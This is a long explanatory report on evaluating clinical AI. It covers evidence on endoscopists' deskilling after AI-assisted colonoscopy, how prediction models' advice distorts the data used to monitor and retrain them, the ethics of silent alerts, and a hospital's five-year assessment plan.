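Smaller studies will report sooner. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *The Long-term Effect of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Colonoscopy* describes a follow-up of 404 people from an earlier randomised trial in Hong Kong. The follow-up will count advanced growths found later. It has too few people to compare cancer rates, but if AI helps clinicians remove clinically important adenomas, fewer advanced ones should appear afterwards.

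HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports fewer interval cancers in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, based on American health records covering more than 3 million colonoscopies. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and patients in the later period have had less time to develop cancer, which could explain the difference unless the investigators counted cancers over equal follow-up.

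NICE's four-year period ends in 2030, before even the first ACCEPT participants reach ten years of follow-up. NICE's review will probably have to rely on the size and type of the adenomas that AI finds and on cancers diagnosed in the first few years after colonoscopy. One company's system is already in a study that counts those cancers.

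## Testing whether clinicians lose or gain skill over time

Most projections of AI's long-term effect assume that doctors' own ability stays the same for decades. But endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, could slowly get worse at finding adenomas by themselves, which would harm patients whenever the software is off or misses something. Or working with AI could instead teach them what to look for, so that patients benefit even when the software is off.

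### Lost skill, missing skill and changed behaviour

People use "deskilling" for three different problems. The first is that an experienced radiologist may lose an ability through lack of practice. This loss matters most when the AI is wrong, because the radiologist is supposed to catch the error.

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill to work without it. Some researchers call this "never-skilling". Patients might not notice for twenty years, until the doctors who trained without AI have retired. By then a hospital could not fix the problem with a refresher course. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review that adds "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the AI's mistakes.

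Clinicians may also keep their skill but look less carefully on days when the AI is off. Patients examined on those days are still harmed, but a warning or a change in routine might be enough to reverse the lapse.

Wang and Baiocchi give a definition that an evaluator can measure:

skilling effect = unaided results of clinicians who have been using AI − unaided results of clinicians who never had it, at the same date

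A negative value means deskilling, and a positive value means that clinicians have learned from the AI. The best-known study of this question did not include any clinicians who never had access to AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared the three months before the trial's AI-on and AI-off days began in late 2021 with the three months after.

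| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). News reports and reviews usually quote this fall but leave out the last column. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% CI 0.63 to 1.02).

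One explanation, which Budzyń and colleagues tend to favour, is that the endoscopists had become less attentive whether or not they were using the software, and the software made up for only half of the loss. They suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already been working with it.

The other explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A randomised trial of the same software found a relative increase in detection of about 20%. If it helped as much in Poland, a rate of 25.3% with AI corresponds to about 21.1% without it (25.3/1.2). The endoscopists achieved 22.4% without AI, which suggests they had lost no skill. But the calculation assumes that their performance with AI had not declined, which is part of what is in dispute.

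The measured differences between patients don't explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the odds ratio at 0.69. Unmeasured differences are a more serious worry. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. Those patients may have been at lower risk, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all unaided patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no withdrawal times, the time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument.

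Two other common objections are weaker than they sound. Detection fell at all four centres, so a lucky few months at the centres with the highest starting rates would not explain the whole decline, although rates did fall furthest there. Adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, which weakens the criticism, repeated in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. Advanced adenomas held steady, but the confidence interval allows for a change of about half in either direction.

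### How a cumulative sum chart works

Comparing two three-month averages says little about when detection changed. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart follows it one procedure at a time. With a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to a running total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. In this invented run, the endoscopist finds two adenomas in the first eight patients and one in the next eight:

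| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–8: adenoma? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Running total | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Patients 9–16: adenoma? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Running total | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

A level slope means that the doctor's detection is on target, and a steady downward slope means that it is below target. Sixteen patients are far too few to judge any doctor, because chance alone often produces a drop of this size.

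To detect a fall in a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a department can keep a running total of scores for how much better each result fits the lower rate than the higher one. A colonoscopy without an adenoma adds ln(0.78/0.72) = 0.08, and one with an adenoma subtracts 0.24. The total never goes below zero, so earlier good results can't hide a later decline. With an alarm threshold of 3, detecting a fall to 22% takes roughly 230 unaided colonoscopies on average, and a false alarm occurs about every 1,900. A doctor who performs 100 unaided colonoscopies a year would need more than two years, so a department should also chart its endoscopists' combined results.

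The chart can allow for changes in the mix of patients by using each patient's expected rate instead of a single target. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older ones. Finding an adenoma would then add 0.85 for a younger patient and 0.64 for an older one.

### The three-year Japanese study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the investigators matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 endoscopists took part.

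Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had AI did well both with and without it. Those who had started below 25% improved only when the AI was on.

How much the stronger group gained without AI is less clear. The commentary says that these doctors continued to improve, while the paper's abstract says that they "maintained a higher ADR" (adenoma detection rate). These differ because a doctor who has always been above a chart's target will have a rising line without getting any better. Three years of ordinary experience could also have raised detection and hidden a small loss caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the study team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists,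 but all 19 endoscopists in that study were experienced.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a much less reassuring conclusion from the same data. Without AI, doctors found adenomas of 6 mm or more significantly more often, and found more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, and argues that the P values are too low for chance to explain the differences. But nobody randomised patients to rooms, so the patients themselves may have differed. Invasive cancers are generally harder to overlook than small adenomas, so the twofold gap is at least as likely to come from which patients went to which room as from the software.

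### What happened in Norway after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

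| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The apparent gain in the top row almost disappears in the odds ratios because they adjust for differences between endoscopists. Doctors with higher rates performed more of the final colonoscopies, while three others performed 14, 17 and 25.

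Pedersen and colleagues conclude that there was no lasting gain or loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors should have improved anyway between the first and last phases, which were 17 months apart on average. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI, nobody can tell whether it slowed their improvement.

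The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. A temporary decline would fit a change in behaviour better than a loss of skill. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Trainees and other specialties

There is very little direct evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched until August 2026 and found only the Polish study, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had already appeared. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

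The most informative experiments with medical novices are encouraging. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had novices diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. One group had AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases. When they diagnosed the last 15 without AI, they were 10 percentage points more accurate (95% CI 6 to 14) than novices who had never had it, and they caught more of the cancers.

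In a separate experiment, novices who had AI only during training were later 3 percentage points more accurate without it, but the share of cancers they caught was about 5 points lower. They had mainly learned to raise fewer false alarms. Researchers who test trainees should therefore report missed disease separately from overall accuracy.

These experiments were short, and the AI in effect supplied mostly correct labels for the practice cases. A teacher's answers might have worked as well or better. In a trial of software that detects cleft lip and palate in unborn babies, trainees taught with AI found 68 to 72% of cases across four tests, compared with 55 to 63% for those taught without it (*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026)). The paper describes some of the gains as performance "with the assistance of" the system, so those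 gains don't show what trainees can do alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools trials that compare detection with and without AI, so it doesn't measure unaided skill after using AI either.

Results from outside medicine are less favourable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites randomised experiments in which people did worse at unaided mathematics and reading after briefly using AI, and a trial in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese students whose homework marks rose and closed-book exam marks fell after they adopted AI.

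The kind of help may explain the difference. A student can copy an answer, but the novices in the study by He and colleagues had to compare the AI's estimate with what they saw on the scan. Cottingham (2026) describes a proposal by Liu's team that trainees fail to acquire skill when AI supplies the answers, when they don't learn which outputs to check, and when they stop noticing their own uncertainty. Monnerat stresses in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that this is a model of the risk and that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

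### Designs that would settle the question

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off sessions on randomly chosen days | Unaided results in real patients | Whether AI or something else caused a change over time |
| The same unaided test for everyone, every six months | Ability on cases of fixed difficulty | How carefully clinicians look when nobody is testing them |
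| Clinicians randomised to start AI at different times | The skilling effect, while some are still waiting | Effects that appear after everyone has started |

The designs work best together. Suppose two groups of endoscopists both detect adenomas in 28% of patients without AI. One group gets AI immediately and the other waits a year. At the end of the year, the group with AI detects adenomas in 24% of patients during AI-off sessions, and the waiting group in 26%. A before-and-after study of the first group would show a loss of 4 percentage points, but the skilling effect is only −2 points because the waiting group's rate also fell by 2.

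A test set can then help distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour. If both groups do equally well on recorded colonoscopies, the doctors using AI probably can still recognise adenomas but are looking less carefully in practice. Recordings don't test how well a doctor moves the instrument to bring hidden growths into view, so a hospital would need to check this separately.

Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design can also measure the skilling effect. It compares the first unaided results of clinicians who have just stopped using AI with those of clinicians who have not yet used it. This comparison is still possible after most of a department has started using AI, provided that a few clinicians never start.

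Skill tests should also account for the time of day. In a Montreal study of 1,700 colonoscopies, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, adenoma detection with AI fell from 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day to 39.9% in later ones, while detection without AI stayed at about 40%. A hospital that held its AI-off sessions only late in the day would therefore get a different result from one that held them early.

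Detecting a small loss of skill requires a large study. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 810 unaided colonoscopies per group, but detecting the 2-point difference in the example takes about 7,300. Neither figure allows for clustering by doctor. To test for never-skilling, the evaluator has to randomise trainees or training programmes and test the trainees unaided years later, because they have no earlier level of skill to compare with.

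### The net effect on patients

A loss of unaided skill does not necessarily mean that patients do worse overall. If AI is available in a share a of procedures, the overall detection rate is

a × (rate with AI) + (1 − a) × (rate without AI)

With AI in 80% of procedures, the Polish figures give 0.8 × 25.3 + 0.2 × 22.4 = 24.7%, which is 3.7 points below the starting rate. Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion:

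| Assumption | Rate to compare with | With AI | Without AI | Overall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused the whole Polish decline | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 24.7% | −3.7 |
| Different patients caused the whole decline | 22.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 24.7% | +2.3 |
| AI raises the starting rate by a fifth, but unaided detection falls by 6 points | 28.4% | 34.1% | 22.4% | 31.7% | +3.3 |

If AI is available 80% of the time, each point gained with it offsets four points lost without it, compared with one point at 50% availability. At 80% availability, the most important comparison is therefore between the aided rate and the rate before AI arrived. A trial that compares only AI-on and AI-off days after the rollout will not provide this comparison.

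The average also hides the full 6-point fall for patients examined without AI in the last row, who may be concentrated in hospitals that cannot afford the software. The sum also gives every adenoma equal weight, although most of the extra ones found with AI are small. If less careful doctors miss larger growths, patients could be worse off even with a higher detection rate.

### Ways to preserve skill

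Staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, suggested requiring clinicians to do a certain amount of work without AI so that they keep practising. This is sensible, but the colonoscopy studies give it mixed support. In Japan, where patients were divided equally between rooms with and without AI, unaided detection did not decline. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. Regular unaided work may be necessary but not sufficient to maintain skill.

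Another option is to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software for finding lung nodules, argues that this preserves their diagnostic skill. Reading the scan first added an average of 78 seconds per case, while showing the marks from the start saved an average of 11 seconds, though both differences could be due to chance. The review measured accuracy and reading time, so the benefit to long-term skill is an inference.

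Monnerat favours AI that asks trainees questions and gives them feedback over AI that gives them a diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy AI to trainees first, because trainees gained most while the AI was on. Trainees also have the most skill still to learn, so a department that follows this advice should test them regularly without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues propose studying explanations of the AI's output and "cognitive forcing", which makes clinicians think before they accept advice. Nobody has yet shown in a clinical trial that either prevents the loss of unaided skill. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

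## Monitoring a system whose advice changes the data it is judged by

Hospitals usually monitor an AI system by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. But clinicians act on those predictions to change what happens, so the comparison can make a useful system look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect the outcomes they are judged by. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that these effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, so a short pilot can miss them.

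### When good treatment looks like false alarms

Suppose software assesses 10,000 patients and flags 1,000. Without treatment, 20% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would die. Clinicians treat every flagged patient, which halves their risk of death.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Clinicians act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,000 flagged patients | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Deaths among 9,000 other patients | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |
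| False alarms for each death among flagged patients | 4 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The alerts have saved 100 lives, but the software now seems to raise about twice as many false alarms for each death it predicts. A committee that saw only the last three rows might switch it off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how a system's advice changes the data it is judged by. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

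### What retraining does to the example

A vendor that sees this apparent decline may retrain the model on recent data, in which patients like those it flagged have a 10% risk of death. If the alert threshold is 15%, the new version will not flag them. Clinicians then stop giving the extra treatment, and 200 of the next 1,000 such patients die. Retraining on these outcomes brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats.

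Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can make scores swing between two values in this way, assuming that each version uses only data collected under the previous one. If clinicians' response increases more gradually with the score, the scores can settle instead. Suppose a score of 20% leads clinicians to cut a patient's risk by half, a score of 10% by a quarter, and so on in proportion. Successive versions then score the same kind of patient at 20%, 10%, 15% and 12.5%, and the scores eventually settle at 13.3%.

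At that point the score matches the observed death rate exactly, so monitoring would find nothing wrong. But 13.3% of these patients die, compared with 10% when clinicians saw the original score, because the lower score prompts less treatment.

Retraining can also hide the cause of a risk. Liley and colleagues describe a score that correctly identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors take patients off the drug, and those patients do well. A new model fitted to their original prescriptions and later outcomes then underestimates the drug's danger.

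An influential simulation by Vaid and colleagues, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, gives the results:

| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | 8% to 15% of the second model's specificity |
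| A hospital uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The second and third scenarios matter to any department that buys several systems, because treatment prompted by one can spoil the data for another even if nobody retrains the first. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models trained on the affected data did worse than the original. These were simulations, so the losses depend on how the researchers assumed clinicians would respond.

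### Predictions that make themselves true

The opposite error occurs when a poor prognosis leads clinicians to give less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and withholds radiotherapy from patients who are not expected to live long, to spare them the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

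Invented figures show what happens to the accuracy report:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 1,000 with slow-growing tumours | 600 | 600 |
| Alive at six months, of 1,000 with fast-growing tumours | 400 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's use has led to 200 additional deaths within six months, and its AUROC has risen.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after a hospital starts using it. In the simple setting they analyze, one yes-or-no characteristic divides patients into two groups, and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If doctors using the model treat only the patients it predicts will do well, and treatment harms neither group, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if a group that was benefiting from treatment stops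 receiving it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on old data, so high accuracy before deployment does not rule out either problem.

In this setting, the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether the new policy helped or harmed patients:

| Patients selected for treatment | Treated before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
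| Those expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those expected to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those expected to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the alert example in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past rollouts and do not recommend it for testing new models. Few hospitals treated everyone or no one beforehand, and a shift in the mix of patients would also change the AUROC.

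Their second result concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to guide treatment, then for every kind of patient, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes. Stable calibration is therefore a poor target for a system meant to prevent the events it predicts.

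Retraining can reinforce a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung (ECMO) only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The hospital therefore stops offering ECMO to such patients, they die, and the model, retrained in 2025, puts their chance of survival at 0%. ECMO may have improved meanwhile, but the hospital's data could not show this because no such patient received it.

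*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. The results for those patients need careful interpretation, because doctors probably make such exceptions for patients who seem stronger than others with the same score.

### Disease that nobody looks for

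Software that detects existing disease can also look more accurate than it is, because clinicians test more of the patients it flags. In the American electrocardiogram trial, clinicians with the AI scanned about half of flagged patients but only 17% of the others. Suppose that 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients have a weak heart, and that clinicians scan them at these same rates. The records would then show about 50 cases among flagged patients and 17 among unflagged ones, so the software's sensitivity would appear to be about 75% when it is really 50%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and a department can correct it by offering the scan to a random sample of unflagged patients.

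### Ordinary drift

Models also become less accurate for reasons unrelated to their advice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in patients, treatments and measurement. The definition of an outcome can change too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one.

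Retraining is the right response to this kind of drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Over six simulated years, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further gain. Predictions in a simulation cannot change whom doctors admit, so the data did not contain the feedback described above.

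The best recent data on drift in live systems come from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four systems for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. In the system that predicts deterioration on hospital wards, AUROC was 0.82 before launch, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 later. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell much sooner, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The decline was closely associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the software ran, and hardly at all with patients' demographics.

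Kopanitsa attributes much of the decline to workflow, but treatment that prevented predicted events could explain part of it. The deterioration and sepsis systems, the two that prompted urgent action, lost the most calibration and came to predict more events than occurred. Whether staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had little association with the decline, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because staff can acknowledge an alert without treating the patient.

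### Telling feedback from drift

| Check | If treatment explains the decline | If ordinary drift explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of unflagged patients | Stay the same | Often change too |
| Treatment after alerts | Increases as accuracy falls | Shows no matching increase |
| Wards that seldom act on alerts | Keep their accuracy | Lose accuracy as well |
| Missing data, equipment and coding | Stay the same | Change at about the same time |
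| Flagged patients whose alerts stayed silent | Do as badly as predicted | No longer match the prediction |

The first check works because the software does not affect outcomes among unflagged patients if it influences care only through its alerts, as Ansari and colleagues show. It fails if clinicians can also see the scores, or if they take the absence of an alert as reassurance. For the third check, the department should confirm that the wards treat similar patients. A jump in outcomes at the alert threshold, measured by regression discontinuity, would also suggest that treatment is affecting outcomes.

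The last check is the most informative because it can separate the two causes when both are present. Suppose the model predicted a 20% risk of death for flagged patients. If 20% die after silent alerts and 10% after visible ones, the model is still accurate and the response to its alerts is saving lives. If the figures are 12% and 6%, the response still halves the risk, but the model now overestimates the risk and needs updating.

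### Four remedies and what they cost

Health systems can record what happened after each alert. Vaid, quoted in Medical Xpress (2023), advises them to track the people whom predictions affect. This takes staff time, and a record that a patient received antibiotics does not show whether the alert prompted the treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that flagged patients whom nobody treated are not an adequate substitute, for judging the model, for a group without scores. Clinicians may have left these patients untreated because they looked well or were too ill to benefit.

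**Estimate the risk without treatment.** Ansari and colleagues correct the observed death rate among flagged patients by adding back the deaths that the alerts prevented:

risk without the software = observed risk + (deaths prevented per patient assessed / share of patients flagged)

In the first example, the software raised the share of patients treated from 0% to 10%, and treatment lowered each treated patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. The alerts therefore prevented 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 deaths per patient assessed, and the corrected risk is 0.10 + 0.01/0.10 = 20%, as it should be. The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of treatment. If the evaluator assumes a reduction of 5 points, the corrected risk is 15%, and at 15 points it is 25%.

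A randomised trial of the treatment is the safest source for that figure. An estimate from hospital records assumes, as target trial emulation does, that the records are complete enough. It also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk, and these become scarce when clinicians trust the alerts. The published method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit software that recalculates a score every 15 minutes.

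**A random share of alerts should stay silent.** For these patients, the software runs but clinicians don't see its output, as in the usual care group of the electrocardiogram trial. To retrain the software, the vendor can combine the silent group with the unflagged patients, counting each silent patient ten times if one alert in ten was silent.

A department needs about 246 silent alerts to estimate a 20% risk to within 5 percentage points, which takes 2,460 alerts if one in ten is silent. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect that predictions change outcomes at all. For risks of 20% and 10%, the formula gives a minimum of 98 patients per group. A study of that size would miss the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance of finding it requires about 196 patients per group. The paper's own test assigns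 predictions by coin toss, which no hospital could do with sick patients, but silencing some genuine alerts is a milder version of that test.

**Keeping the data from before deployment** costs almost nothing and gives later versions a test set that the software's advice has not affected. But the data become outdated. After five years, a model that does well on them may be well suited to the patients, drugs and laboratory tests the hospital had then, rather than those it has now.

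Monitoring does not always require randomisation. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts readmission to hospital, where clinicians could respond by booking an early follow-up appointment. Ordinary monitoring was erratic, detecting some declines before any other method and others later than almost all of them. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the most reliable checked whether predictions were too extreme in any group of patients. It worked about as well when clinicians chose who got follow-up as when follow-up was assigned at random, provided that the records captured the reasons for clinicians' choices. In an earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) found that too much trust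 in a model may delay the detection of its decline.

### Is it ethical to silence an alert?

If responding to an alert cuts a patient's risk of death from 20% to 10%, each silent alert leads to 0.1 extra deaths on average, and the 246 needed above would lead to about 25. Most of the patients affected by silent alerts would never know that the software had flagged them. Ansari and colleagues object that silent alerts amount to a permanent randomised trial, which becomes harder to defend once the software is part of standard care.

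Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine a method similar to silent alerts, where the hospital gives some patients no score. They accept that this may not be in those patients' interests. Randomised trials are usually justified on the grounds that nobody knows which option is better, but that justification also fails here, because withholding a helpful score deprives patients of a benefit and the hospital has no reason to use an unhelpful one.

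They mainly reply that the alternatives also harm patients. A model that nobody updates becomes less accurate, and one retrained on affected data may miss the patients most in need. In the first example, if retraining ended the alerts, 100 more of every 1,000 such patients would die. Patients without a score also keep their doctor's judgement and access to every treatment.

The argument for withholding some of the software's advice is weaker if a good trial has already measured the treatment's effect, because the hospital can then correct its figures without withholding any. Like the argument for keeping some clinics without AI, it is stronger while nobody knows whether the software helps.

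Asking for consent is not an easy solution, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model retrained on their data may be wrong for everyone else. Withholding scores from whole clinics treats patients in the same clinic equally, but makes care depend on where patients live. Withholding scores without consent could also damage trust in the health service if patients found out.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether it is ethical to withhold a score from some patients depends on the system. A Scottish score called SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year. GPs treat it as one piece of information among many, so withholding it for some patients would probably do little immediate harm. There is also a need for data that the score hasn't influenced. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that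 when version 4 was built, GPs could already see version 3 and might be acting on it. Epic's sepsis alert, by contrast, is for patients who may need treatment within minutes and are often too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding it would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

That verdict assumes the sepsis alert helps patients. A hospital that has not yet switched on such an alert can run it silently for everyone for a few months without taking anything away from current care. This gives the department a baseline unaffected by the software, although it will become outdated like any other data from before deployment.

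## A five-year assessment plan for a hospital department

A department can do several tests with its own patients, such as running an alert silently before launch, but it can't answer some questions alone, however carefully it keeps its records. A hypothetical surgical department admits 2,000 patients a year, of whom about 40 (2%) die within 30 days. It plans to buy software that recalculates each patient's risk every hour from vital signs and blood tests, and messages the ward doctor and the nurse in charge when the risk crosses a threshold. The seller claims that the alert reduces deaths by 20% and offers a five-year contract.

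### What one department can detect

Deaths vary from year to year even if care stays the same. With 2,000 patients a year and a 2% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 40 and the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3, so in most years the department will have between 28 and 52 deaths. If the seller is right, the expected number falls to 32, which is still inside that range.

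| | One department | Ten departments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 40 | 400 |
| Chance variation (95% of years) | ±12 | ±39 |
| Deaths avoided if the seller is right | 8 | 80 |
| Chance of detecting this by comparing one year before with one year after | 16% | 85% |

Pooling ten departments multiplies the deaths avoided by 10 but the chance variation by only about 3 (√10). Collecting data for longer in one department works less well. Comparing the five years before the alert with the five years after would give the department only a 57% chance of detecting the effect, and other changes in surgery over those ten years could also affect the number of deaths.

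The 85% figure holds only if nothing else affected deaths, and pooling does not remove that weakness of before-and-after comparisons. It is safer to pick five departments at random to start using the AI while the other five wait. Each group then has half as many patients, so the comparison takes two years to reach the same 85%, and longer if the departments' death rates differ for other reasons.

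Detecting an effect on late outcomes takes far more patients. Suppose that 20% of the department's patients die within five years, mostly from causes the alert cannot affect. Even if all eight people saved in a year are still alive five years later, five-year deaths fall only from 400 to 392, while chance alone could move the number by 35 in either direction. A comparison of ten departments with the alert and ten without it would have a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take a year's patients from about 80 departments in each group.

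These figures largely determine who should measure what. The department can monitor events that are frequent or that it can trace to the software in a single patient: whether alerts arrive, how staff use and override them, near misses and early harms. A network of departments can measure deaths within 30 days, but only a national registry is likely to have enough patients to measure survival and disability years later. The department contributes to this wider work by keeping a good log, sending its data and letting the network choose its start date at random.

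### Questions for the seller

The seller's brochure reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for predicting death within 30 days, and says that two in three alerts are correct. At those rates, the software would flag 32 of the 40 patients who die in this department each year and 196 of the 1,960 who survive. Of these 228 alerts, 14% would be correct. Two in three would be correct only in a department where about one patient in five dies within 30 days.

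The department should put these questions in writing:

1. How many deaths lie behind the claimed 20%, and what care did the comparison patients receive?
2. Which version of the software produced each result, and is it the version on sale?
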